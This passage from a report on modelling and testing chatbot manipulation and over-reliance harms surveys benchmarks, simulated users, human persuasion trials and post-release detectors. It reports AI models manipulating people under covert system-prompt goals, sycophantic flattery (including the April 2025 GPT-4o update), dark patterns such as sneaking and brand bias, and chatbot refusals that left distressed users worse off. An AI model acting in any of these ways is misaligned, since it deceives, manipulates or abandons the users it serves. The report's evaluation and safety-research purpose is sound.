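Because the data has so many gaps, a sceptic could say that the numbers only make guesses look like measurements. The Compass example supports this. Its figure of 233 people sounds exact, but in the simple version one poorly known input could move the total anywhere from 20 to 400. Adding detail may make this worse. Some of the 22 experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper warned that a complex model built on poor data can give a false sense of accuracy. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures in their cyber report.

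They defend publishing the figures anyway, because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. Numerical estimates can also be tested. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise occurs, the model needs revising, but a forecast of "significant" damage is consistent with almost any outcome. A team that refuses to estimate still has to choose what to do first, so it relies on guesses that nobody has written down.

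This defence works best when a team is comparing options. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different totals and still rank two fixes in the same order. In the Compass example, each group gets 1,000 bad endorsements, so protecting the high-risk tenth is the better choice as long as its members come to harm more often than other users, whatever the exact rates. A team that only needs to rank options can use broad bands. Murray and colleagues describe a ten-level grid by Wisakanto and colleagues whose bands span orders of magnitude, so a team using it doesn't have to choose between estimates of 100 and 233 people.

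The defence is much weaker when a company uses a low total to argue that its product is safe, because any list of scenarios leaves some out. Participants at the workshop thought that many current methods therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. For a release decision, the team should use the high end of its range and state which steps are guesses.

A team can sometimes do without numerical estimates. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six risks from hazard to harm without using probabilities, to find points where someone could intervene. An estimate is worth the effort only if it could change what the team does. For example, Compass doesn't need to know how many users ask about giving up their heart medicine before it trains the model to send them to a doctor.

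## Turning scenarios into tests and monitoring

After training the model to send people to a doctor before they stop taking heart medicine, the Compass team has to test whether the training worked. Asking the model "Should I stop taking my heart tablets?" is a weak test, because the scenario is about someone who has already half decided to stop. He feels well, the tablets make him tired, and he has been complaining about them to Compass for weeks.

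To build a better test, the team must decide what to ask the model, what counts as a failure, what to compare the result with, and what result would make it act. It might write 50 versions of the conversation, some with a single question and some with twenty turns of sympathy about side effects before the question. A reply fails if it supports stopping the tablets or explains how to stop without medical advice. A flat refusal to discuss the tablets also fails, since the user may then stop without talking to anyone. The team runs the same conversations on the old version of the model, and decides in advance to delay the release if the new version gives even one reply that supports stopping.

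That test covers only the model's side of the scenario. The other steps need other methods, and each method leaves something out.

| Kind of test | What it could establish about the heart medicine scenario | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | How often the model supports stopping in set conversations | Whether it gives in to a user who argues back |
| Simulated users | Whether it gives in over a long, changing conversation | Whether real patients write or react like that |
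| Experiments with people | Whether talking to the model changes people's choices | The effect on real heart patients, whom nobody could ethically put at risk |
| Monitoring after release | How often such replies reach real users | What the users did next |

### Fixed prompts

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, built one for dark patterns. They wrote prompts meant to provoke each pattern, used language models to produce more, and ended up with 660 in six categories:

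- brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products;
- user retention, mainly through false friendship;
- sycophancy, here meaning dishonesty that reinforces what the user already believes;
- anthropomorphism, or presenting the chatbot as a person;
- harmful generation, such as writing misinformation on request;
- sneaking, or changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it.

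Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and three language models judged the answers. On average, 48% of answers showed the dark pattern the prompt tested for. The rate was 13% for sycophancy and 79% for sneaking.

The prompts were designed to bring out dark patterns, so the 48% average does not estimate how often users meet them. Rates also varied widely around that average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate, 30%, but the judges found sneaking in 84% of its replies to the sneaking prompts. All fourteen models are now old, so the scores are mainly of interest as an example of the method.

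A score also depends heavily on how the test defines the behaviour. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with the person in the wrong in 51% of quarrels, while DarkBench's sycophancy rate was 13%. The two tests use different prompts and definitions, so a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products". Their benchmark records only what a model writes, so it doesn't establish that developers intended the preference. A model could have picked it up from its training text instead.

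Fixed prompts are easy to run and repeat, so they work well for comparing one version of a model with the next. They become less useful if a developer trains on them, as Kran and colleagues suggest doing to remove the patterns. The model could then score well just by learning the test, and the developer would need new prompts to check whether it had.

### Simulated users

Unlike a fixed prompt, a simulated user can react to the model's replies by arguing, complaining or changing the subject. Simulated users are also cheap, and researchers can expose them to replies that would be unethical to try on people. But they are useful only if they behave enough like people.

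*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people who worked through 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and lacked realistic frustration, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

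The same faults could distort the heart medicine test in either direction, although neither study was about manipulation. An overly cooperative simulated patient might accept the first suggestion to see a doctor and never apply the pressure that makes the model give in. It might also follow bad advice that a real patient would question.

More direct evidence on reliance comes from *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026), which repeated an earlier experiment with language models in the human role. In the original experiment, 50 people saw the opening words of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up themselves. On college maths questions, they relied on the AI 90% of the time when the opening sounded certain and 15% when it sounded unsure. In the same two cases, one of the models, Phi 3.5, relied on it 95% and 83%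 of the time, while another model never relied on it.

Even the model closest to the human figures was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. When predicting how reliance differs between subjects such as maths and law, its average error was 8.3 points, worse than the 4.6 points from assuming that the subject makes no difference. All the models were fairly small or old. A current one might do better, but a team would have to check it against people before trusting it.

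### Persuading a model instead of a person

Simulated users can also make a model look dangerously persuasive. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a risk report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested ten models as persuaders. In one test, the persuader reversed a simulated voter's opinion in 82% to 99% of conversations, depending on the model. In another, it changed how the voter voted in 65% to 94%.

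The voter was another language model, which makes these figures less alarming than they look beside the 48% of opponents whom an AI won over in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. In the first test, any movement in the intended direction counted as success, even if the voter still disagreed at the end. The researchers themselves conclude that models are easily influenced, partly because their training rewards pleasing the user. The scores may therefore reflect how compliant the voter was as much as how persuasive the other model was.

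The models also rank differently on the two tests. Of the ten, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest success rate at reversing opinions and the highest at changing votes, so a team that ran only one test could have called it either the safest or the most dangerous, depending on the test.

The first version of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), tested persuasion on people. Its 8,913 participants discussed topics such as nuclear energy and self-driving cars with one of ten earlier models, and rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after the conversation. Liu, Yu and colleagues summarise the result as a strong link between a model's general ability and its success at persuasion. They did not repeat the human experiment with the new models, so their finding that newer models are more persuasive applies only to persuading other models.

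Tests like these are still useful for protecting AI agents that negotiate or buy things for people. The researchers trained two small models to hold their positions, which reduced the models' average shifts in opinion by 62% and 49%. This training would help an AI agent resist a pushy sales bot, but it wouldn't help a person talking to one.

### Ten thousand people and a biased adviser

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published the most thorough human test so far. It consisted of nine experiments with 10,101 participants in total, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The experiments used Gemini 3 Pro, and Google had reported some earlier results when it assessed the model against the company's manipulation threshold.

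Participants first gave an opinion or preference on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- **Information cards.** Participants read six short statements that together favoured one side.
- **A covert goal.** Participants chatted with the model for at least five turns. It had secret instructions to promote one side, but also instructions not to invent information or deceive.
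- **A covert goal and manipulation.** The model had the same kind of goal, with instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and made two decisions, one involving their own bonus money. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
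| What participants judged | A policy, such as police use of live facial recognition | How to split an imaginary $1,000 between a safe and a risky fund | Which of two supplements to take |
| Decision without money | Sign a petition | Ask to speak to a financial adviser | Ask to speak to a health adviser |
| Decision with money | Donate some of a $3 bonus | Stake some of a $1 bonus on the chosen split | Give up some of a bonus for a trial pack |

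The next table gives some of the results as percentages calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the model.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
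| Finance: staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial pack | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In policy and finance, the chatbot changed more people's opinions than the cards did, whether or not it had instructions to manipulate. Decisions changed less than opinions. The difference in donations and all the differences in trial-pack purchases were too small to rule out chance.

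The researchers then used another language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attacks on another group. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the covert goal. The second figure is worrying because a business could write such a goal into a system prompt and get manipulative replies without asking for them.

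The extra cues made no clear difference to what people did. Instructions to manipulate had a significant effect in only three of twelve comparisons across the three subjects and four outcomes. Two of those three were in health, where the researchers didn't count cues, so the evidence that more cues don't mean more influence comes mainly from policy.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it attacked another group or cast doubt on people and institutions around the user. These are only correlations; for example, the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

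The cue counts are uncertain. The judging model was correct on about 95% of clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set. Experts agreed with the judging model slightly more than with lay raters, but that agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The team also ran the policy conversations with simulated participants, and the cue rates more than doubled, to 64.5% and 22.3%. The researchers think simulated participants probably behave differently from people. They could also push the model to act more adversarially in simulation than with real participants, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, a developer who ran only the simulation would have a very different idea of how the model behaves.

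### Differences between subjects and countries

Akbulut and colleagues report that the chatbot was most effective in finance and least effective in health, compared with the cards. This ranking depends on how good the cards were. Among people who already leaned towards the favoured side, or had no view, the researchers counted those who moved at least half of the remaining distance towards full agreement:

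| Subject | Cards | Covert goal and manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17% | 49% |
| Policy | 47% | 56% |
| Health | 58% | 59% |

On this measure, the chatbot had its highest rate in health, but it looks ineffective there because the cards did almost as well. The cards may have done well because they were written as reviews by other users. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable. The researchers suggest that the model's safety training on medical topics made it less engaging.

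A team should therefore choose a comparison that matches what its users would otherwise do. Without Compass, someone choosing a loan might use a price comparison site, so a one-sided card would make Compass look better or worse than it is.

Results in India differed significantly from the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Britain and the United States differed significantly from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more ready to commit to an action on policy and health, but fewer of them became surer of their opinion.

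The comparison between countries pools all three conditions, including the people who only read cards, so it shows how readily participants changed their minds or acted, not how much the chatbot added. The policies also differed by country. The results therefore don't show that chatbots manipulate Indians more easily, but they are a reason not to launch Compass in India based on a British trial alone.

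The researchers list several limits. Nobody could come to real harm, and the conversations were text only. The experiments studied individuals rather than groups, and didn't cover companionship, romance, mental health or manipulation tailored to vulnerable people. The outcome measures also count any change in the intended direction, including changes caused by good arguments.

### Hidden motives in everyday advice

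In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tried to study conversations closer to ordinary chatbot use than arguments about policy. They had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States choose a practical question, on a subject such as work, money or relationships, and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns.

Some participants talked to a chatbot with a harmful hidden motive, such as making them more dependent on it, getting them to spend money or drawing out private details. Others talked to one with a benign hidden motive, such as encouraging them to seek support offline. A third group talked to a chatbot with no hidden motive. Within each group, the chatbot had a profile of the participant in half of the conversations.

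People's beliefs moved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale in the intended direction when the AI had a harmful motive, but hardly moved when its motive was benign. Many people probably agreed with the benign message from the start, which left little room for movement, so the difference doesn't show that harmful advice is inherently more persuasive. The AI's knowledge of the participant made no significant difference, which is consistent with the small effect of personalisation in the political experiments.

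The team then applied several existing methods for detecting manipulation to these conversations, and none of the scores correlated well with how far people's beliefs had moved. Four language models did better when asked to predict the change directly. Their predictions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual change, so the best model accounted for about a fifth of the variation between people.

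According to the paper's abstract, the models underestimate the size of the change, but in the detailed results two of the four overestimate it. A company could use such predictions to choose which conversations to examine first, but the predictions are far too rough to replace an experiment or to establish whether a particular person was influenced.

### What a single session misses

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object that nearly all research on chatbot persuasion measures people's opinions just before and after exposure to a chatbot. In their view, persuasion also depends on what people think the chatbot is, whom they think it serves and what happens over the following months. One person can take a reply as expert advice while another takes the same reply as a company script.

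In the DebunkBot study, a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Belief in the theories fell on average, but a rereading of the transcripts showed that some participants resisted because they found the chatbot naive. One told it that it "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth". Others became angry. Some of these people may have left with a stronger belief in the conspiracy, or with a distrust of all chatbots, which an average would hide.

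Wardle and colleagues also argue that a randomised trial cannot control the treatment, because every conversation is different. This part of their objection is weaker, since researchers who assign people to chatbots at random can still measure the average effect of using one chatbot instead of another. The trial alone would not show which part of the conversation mattered, but reading transcripts or varying the instructions would help researchers find out.

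The point about time is stronger, because a fifteen-minute session cannot show whether influence accumulates, fades or spreads to other people. The three-week and four-week trials of sycophancy and everyday chatbot use show that longer experiments are possible, although few teams have the resources to run one for each new model. Wardle and colleagues recommend adding interviews, repeated measurements and close reading of transcripts, and publishing the chatbot's exact instructions so others can repeat the work.

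For Compass, this could mean inviting some participants back a month after a trial and asking what they did, whom they talked to and whether they still think the advice was good. Even thirty such interviews might reveal a path to harm that the team had not thought of, though thirty people are too few to show how common it is.

### Monitoring after release

Tests before release can't cover everything millions of users will say, so a company also needs to monitor the product once people are using it. Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft built detectors for eight behaviours in the AI's replies: claiming to be conscious, to have lived a human life, to have a body or to feel emotions; asking the user to stay for the AI's own sake; presenting the AI as a substitute for people; promising to agree with the user whatever happens; and helping to violate someone's privacy.

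To get enough examples, the researchers used a language model to write prompts likely to bring out each behaviour and collected 47,062 replies from several models. A language model then labelled each reply for all eight behaviours. One person checked a sample of 2,959 labels and agreed with 92.4% of them.

Using a large model to judge every reply in a busy service would be expensive, so the best detector works in two stages. A small, cheap program picks out suspicious replies, then a large model judges only those, and the detector flags the ones it confirms. In a test against human labels, the first stage cut the large model's work by 73%.

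Across the eight behaviours, the two-stage detector had an average precision of 0.86, meaning about one flag in seven was wrong, and an average recall of 0.76, meaning it missed about a quarter of the real cases. All the detectors did worst on claims to feel emotions.

The detectors' performance outside the test is less certain. The researchers also tried them on conversations with the companion app Replika that users had posted on Reddit. Checks on 100 flags suggested a precision of about 76% for the two-stage detector. The large model alone flagged more than a quarter of the app's replies as claims to have a body, mostly because the chatbot narrated its actions during role-play.

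In about 10,000 replies from ordinary chatbot conversations, the two-stage detector flagged 1.5% and the large model alone flagged 0.4%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the two-stage detector flags a reply only if the large model agrees, so it should flag fewer replies than the large model alone.

The behaviours also cluster. In 705 conversations from participants in research on delusional spirals, after a reply that showed one of the behaviours, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to show the same one. Different behaviours also tended to appear together. One such reply may lead to another, or some conversations may be full of them from the start. Either way, a company can learn more from a pattern of flags than from a single flag.

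Akpinar and colleagues call for research that compares patterns of flags with independent evidence about what happened to users, and they warn against using the flags to judge individuals.

### Why most alarms can be false

The precision of 0.86 comes from a test that the researchers had deliberately filled with examples of the behaviours. The behaviours are much rarer in ordinary use, so false alarms can outnumber real cases, as in the earlier example of unusually attached ChatGPT users. This is called the base-rate problem.

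Suppose that one reply in 1,000 shows one of the behaviours, that the detector finds 76% of these, and that it wrongly flags 1% of all other replies. The 1% is an assumption. In 100,000 replies:

- 100 show a behaviour, and the detector flags 76 of them;
- 99,900 do not, and the detector flags 999 of them;
- the total is 1,075 flags, of which 76 are right, or about 7%.

To keep a precision of 86% at this base rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless reply in 8,000.

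If risky replies cluster in a few conversations, counting flags per conversation can get round the problem. Suppose the same detector monitors 10,000 conversations of 20 replies each. Forty conversations contain five risky replies each and the other conversations contain none, so the overall rate is still one reply in 1,000. The company can choose how many flags a conversation needs before anyone looks at it.

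| Flags needed | Risky conversations found | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flagged conversations that are risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 of 40 | 1,814 | 2% |
| 2 | 40 of 40 | 168 | 19% |
| 3 | 37 of 40 | 10 | 79% |

Waiting for three flags makes most alarms correct and misses only three risky conversations. The improvement is this large only if false alarms are independent of one another. Role-play on Replika suggests that someone writing a love story with a chatbot might set off ten false alarms in a row, so the company should measure false alarms in whole conversations before it chooses a rule.

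The rule also has to suit the harm. Compass could wait for three flags before reviewing a conversation for signs that it encourages dependence, because that harm builds up slowly. But it has to review a reply that supports giving up heart medicine after a single flag, since one such reply may be enough to kill someone. If a detector for those replies performed as in the example, reviewers would have to read about 14 flagged replies to find each real one, which is a reasonable amount of work for a mistake that serious.

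## Checking whether the framework itself is sound

A detector can catch nearly every reply it targets and still protect nobody, if those replies aren't the ones that hurt people. Suppose the Compass team trains its model to stop claiming feelings, and monitoring confirms that such claims have almost disappeared. If users were coming to harm because Compass agreed with their bad plans, then the framework led the team to test for the wrong thing, and just as many people will be hurt as before.

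Five checks can reveal such mistakes. From easiest to hardest, they test whether known incidents fit the framework, whether two analysts apply it the same way, whether experts and users find it complete, whether its measures capture what they are named after, and whether it predicts harm in new cases.

### Do known incidents fit?

For the first check, the team collects incidents it did not use to build the framework and tries to place each one in a category. If 8 out of 50 fit nowhere, and 6 of those involve a chatbot that refused to help someone in distress, the framework needs a category for refusals. A perfect fit can also be a bad sign, because a category as broad as "harm to users" would include all 50 incidents without identifying what to fix.

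*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 reported cases that a team could use. In one, an American eating-disorder charity launched a chatbot to replace the people on its helpline, and the chatbot told callers to cut their calories drastically. LCAM covers this case because its ethical layer includes undeserved authority. The case fits poorly into the chain from feature to harm, which describes persuasion, because the chatbot may simply have been wrong.

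Incident databases can supply more cases, but only those that somebody reported. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news articles about AI and labels each story an incident if harm occurred, or a hazard if harm plausibly could occur. One entry, *Potential Manipulation by AI Chatbots Raises Ethical Concerns*, covers several articles warning that chatbots could use private data to personalise persuasion. The monitor labels it a hazard because the articles report no harm. An AI system wrote both the entry's summary and the reasons for its label.

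That entry is evidence of what journalists had written, not of how often chatbots manipulate people. People who don't notice the manipulation can't report it, and a friendship that fades over a year involves no single event for journalists to cover. The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also worried that developers publicise successes more readily than failures, that incident reports often lack detail, and that it is hard to tell how much of the harm was due to the AI.

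The list of 18 cases has similar problems. It gives three cases for each of six types of harm: addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. One Florida man appears under both addiction and homicide, and a British man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II appears under both homicide and psychosis. Another case involves researchers posing as teenagers. That leaves at most 15 separate cases with real users, and three of those may concern the same boy. Seven of the 15 ended with the user's death. Deaths and lawsuits attract attention, so a framework could fit this list well and still omit less visible harms, such as a user losing contact with family.

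### Do two analysts agree?

For the second check, two people code the same conversations without consulting each other. Suppose two reviewers look for cognitive overreach in 100 Compass conversations:

| | Reviewer B finds overreach | Reviewer B finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A finds overreach | 4 | 6 |
| Reviewer A finds none | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 88 conversations, which sounds good. But each of them found overreach in only 10, so they would often agree by luck. If they had picked their 10 at random, they would be expected to agree on 82% of conversations (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers got from chance towards perfect agreement:

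kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

Researchers often want a kappa of at least 0.6, though that figure is only a convention. The score is low here because the reviewers agreed on just 4 of the 16 conversations in which either of them found overreach. They should discuss the other 12, rewrite the definition and then code 100 new conversations. If kappa stays low, the team shouldn't publish counts of cognitive overreach.

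Labels from a language model need the same check. Only 2.7% of the labels in Akpinar and colleagues' data are positive, so a program that always answered "no" would match 97.3% of them. The 92.4% agreement with a human reviewer came from a sample with more positive examples, but only one person labelled that sample, so we don't know how often two people would agree. The model labelled each reply three times, and 86.8% of the labels were the same every time, so it is fairly consistent, but its labels could still be wrong.

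Improving agreement can reduce coverage. Akpinar and colleagues chose behaviours defined narrowly enough to label reliably from a single reply. Their eight behaviours include a promise to agree with the user whatever happens, but not ordinary flattery or an abrupt refusal, which are harder to define and probably much more common. They say the list is not exhaustive.

### Do experts and users recognise it?

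For *From Lived Experience to Insight* (2024), Chandra, Naik and colleagues surveyed 283 people who had lived with mental health problems and said a chatbot had affected them badly. (This is not the Chandra team that simulated delusional spirals.) From 290 usable accounts, the researchers listed 19 AI behaviours, 21 psychological effects and 15 contexts, such as loneliness or a history of trauma.

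The researchers then held three one-hour workshops with seven members of an advisory board on technology and mental health. In the first, participants said what was missing from the lists, and the researchers revised them. In the second, participants chose the behaviours and effects that most needed attention. In the third, they went through a story about a user called Alex and marked where the chatbot or Alex should have acted differently.

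The accounts described behaviours that safety tests often neglect, such as emotional insensitivity and refusing to help. One person asked for ways to reduce anxiety and felt worse when the chatbot refused without properly explaining why. The researchers use two fictional characters based on the survey to illustrate how the same behaviour could affect people differently. After an argument with his sister, John asks how to calm down, and the chatbot tells him to express his anger more directly. He ignores the advice and trusts the chatbot less. Leah, who has struggled with her body image, asks how to feel in control, and the chatbot suggests that she restrict her diet, which pushes her back towards habits she has been fighting.

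About half of the accounts described some interference with daily life, but only one person was unable to carry out daily activities. These outcomes are much less severe than those in a list in which nearly half of the cases ended in death. Neither source shows how common harm is, since the survey accepted only people who had had a bad experience.

The researchers settled their categories by discussion, so there is no kappa score measuring agreement between them. They acknowledge that seven workshop participants are too few to generalise from. The participants also helped to revise the taxonomy, so their approval is not an independent test of it. A stronger check would be to show the finished taxonomy to new people and ask them to place their own experiences in it. The taxonomy would fail if many of them couldn't, or if each new group added several categories.

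Reviewers can also contradict each other. One workshop participant wanted chatbots to refuse to give any medical advice, although people in the survey had described refusals as harmful. A team has to find out which kinds of refusal hurt people and which protect them, because adding another category won't settle the disagreement.

Later studies differ in whether they account for the user's context. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) varied both the simulated user's vulnerability and what the user wanted from the chatbot. The same aim could be fairly safe for a user with one vulnerability and harmful for a user with another, which supports Chandra, Naik and colleagues' emphasis on context. Akpinar and colleagues left the user's circumstances out of their measurements.

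### Does a manipulation score measure manipulation?

A measure has construct validity if it captures the thing it is named after. The survey by Chandra, Naik and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. Its option "Manipulation/Targeted Persuasion" covered any chatbot that tried to manipulate or persuade the user, so someone whom a chatbot had persuaded with good reasons to see a doctor could tick the same box as someone it had frightened into buying insurance.

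The team can test a manipulation score on replies where manipulation and persuasion come apart:

| What Compass tells the user | Does the user switch loans? | Manipulation score should be | Persuasion score should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new loan costs £30 a month less, which is true | Yes | Low | High |
| The new loan costs £30 a month less, which is true | No | Low | Low |
| The offer ends tonight, which is false | Yes | High | High |
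| The offer ends tonight, which is false | No | High | Low |

The first and last rows matter most. If the honest reply that worked gets a higher manipulation score than the false deadline that failed, the score is measuring persuasion. By this standard, Akbulut and colleagues measured persuasion when they recorded changes of opinion, and came closer to measuring manipulation when they counted manipulative cues. The weak link between cue counts and opinion change doesn't show that the counts are wrong, since an attempt at manipulation can fail.

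Other labels need the same scrutiny. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues classify as "addiction" a case in which a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 15-year-old to cut himself. Their description is mostly about self-harm and hostility towards his parents, not compulsive use. A company that used such cases to measure addiction could improve its score by handling self-harm better, without reducing compulsive use.

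### Does it predict harm in new cases?

The hardest check is whether the framework's risk factors appear before harm occurs in cases that weren't used to build the framework. The team would finalize its definitions, then collect new cases of harm and a comparison group of similar users who weren't harmed. People who didn't know which users had been harmed would code the conversations from before the harm.

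Suppose the risk factors appear in 24 of 30 harmed users, or 80%. If they appear in 60 of 300 unharmed users, or 20%, they help predict harm. If they appear in 240 of the 300, they are equally common in both groups and don't help predict harm.

Jackson and colleagues explain that insurers can compare flood models with records of real floods, but nobody can do this for AI catastrophes that haven't happened. Chatbots have already been involved in harm to individuals, so a lack of real cases is a weaker excuse for not testing threat models of manipulation and over-reliance. The main obstacles are cost and access to private conversations.

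The simulation that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues built from their 18 cases looks like a test of prediction, but it answers a different question. It had five steps:

1. GPT-5 summarised what the chatbot did in each case and what happened to the user.
2. GPT-5 wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 groups, defined by age, gender and income. This gave 2,160 scenarios.
3. For each scenario, GPT-5 wrote a series of messages in which the user's condition worsened through three to five clinical stages.
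4. The researchers sent these messages to four models: GPT-5, Gemma 3, Llama 4 Maverick and Euryale, a model popular for role-play.
5. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply made the situation better, worse or neither.

The judging model rated 53% of the replies as making things better and 37% as making them worse. The average share of helpful replies ranged from 25.8% for Euryale to 86.7% for GPT-5. The models handled depression better than addiction or homicide, and they often missed indirect signs of danger. In one scenario about suicide, a user described putting the bills on automatic payment, writing down passwords and leaving the house deed in a folder for a niece. Gemma praised this as practical and brave.

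The researchers also report that 54.8% of the harmful replies came in the first two stages, and conclude that models miss early warning signs. About half of the messages came from those stages, so the figure is less striking than it sounds. A better comparison leaves out the neutral replies. Of the rest, 48% made things worse in the first stage, compared with 35% in the fourth.

These results show how four models responded to situations like the known cases. They can't show that bad replies lead to harm, because GPT-5 had written the user's messages in advance and the user got worse whatever the chatbot said. The judging model saw a description of the scenario, including the harm to expect, but not the earlier conversation. The researchers left the conversation out so that earlier replies wouldn't influence each judgement, but this made the judge poor at detecting harm that builds up over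 many turns.

Testing a framework on the cases that shaped it would be circular even with real users. Suppose a team reads 18 cases, notices that 16 of the users were attached to their chatbots, and adds attachment to its list of risk factors. If it then tests the list on the same 18 cases, it will find attachment in 16 of them, even if attachment is equally common among users who came to no harm. Changing a user's age or income doesn't solve the problem, because each variation keeps the pattern the team took from the original case.

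The results may also favour GPT-5, because it wrote the scenarios it was tested on and another OpenAI model did the judging. The researchers acknowledge this risk and recommend checking the judgements against those of clinicians. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* has a better design, because its main judging models were not among the chatbots tested.

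A team that can't follow hundreds of users can still check part of its framework. Jackson and colleagues suggest using randomised trials to test single assumptions. The savings-account experiment would test the assumed link between attachment and following bad advice. If warmth didn't make people more likely to follow bad advice, the team would have to revise that link, regardless of the rest of the framework.

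### How the layered schemes score

None of the main layered schemes has passed the checks for construct validity or prediction. The table covers the other three checks. "Open" means the evidence doesn't yet answer the question.

| Scheme | Known incidents fit | Analysts agree | Experts or users find it complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the model (Weidinger and colleagues) | Partly: existing safety tests fit, which is not the same as incidents | Open | Open |
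| LCAM (Reani and Tian) | One published dialogue | Open | Open |
| Time (Ifländer and colleagues) | Only harm that works through emotion | Open | Open |
| Feature to harm (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Weak on unintended errors | Open | Open |
| Extended LINDDUN (Liao and colleagues) | Partly: threats in a second product fit, which is not the same as incidents | Open | Open |
| Behaviour, effect and context (Chandra, Naik and colleagues) | Partly: 290 accounts, which also shaped it | Open: settled by discussion | Partly: seven reviewers |

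Reani and Tian write that LCAM is not "a validated coding instrument or causal model", and that one dialogue cannot establish how common the failures are or whether reviewers would code them reliably. They add that reasonable people may disagree about how much warmth or refusal is appropriate, so even trained reviewers may differ on what counts as overreach. They plan to test LCAM's reliability on more conversations and whether audits that use it give better diagnoses.

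Akpinar and colleagues have done more to test their labels, but their eight risk factors have not been shown to predict harm either. They treat choosing which behaviours to monitor as separate from measuring them, and say the choice depends partly on values. A detector could therefore find every instance of a chatbot claiming to have emotions without showing whether such claims harm users.

### Using a framework that nobody has validated

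Reani and Tian defend their framework as a source of questions. An auditor using it might ask whether a chatbot distinguishes a user's feelings from facts, or whether a user would notice a warning when relying on an answer. These questions can be useful even if the five layers are wrong, because the auditor answers them by looking at the product. If the warning is easy to see, the auditor has lost only a little time.

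That is a good defence of using an unvalidated framework to plan tests or search for problems. It is weaker if reviewers stop looking for anything the framework leaves out. Reani and Tian acknowledge that a framework can hide some harms while revealing others. A team can guard against this by having some reviewers read conversations without the framework and comparing their findings with those of reviewers who use it. If the reviewers without it find as many real problems as the others, the framework isn't helping.

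The defence doesn't cover scores, rankings or claims that a product is safe. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about risk models, which can be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another. Compass can use LCAM today to decide which conversations to read. But it should show that two reviewers would count overreach in the same way before it announces that overreach has fallen by 30%, and it needs evidence that fewer users came to harm before it claims that the fall has protected them.

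## What threat models have caught and missed in practice

Compass is imaginary, so we can write examples in which its safeguards work. Real products have a more mixed record, because a company can identify a risk but never test for it, or run the right test and ignore the result.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

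According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had already been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, discouraged sycophancy, and researchers were studying emotional reliance. But none of this had become a test that a model had to pass before release. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide.

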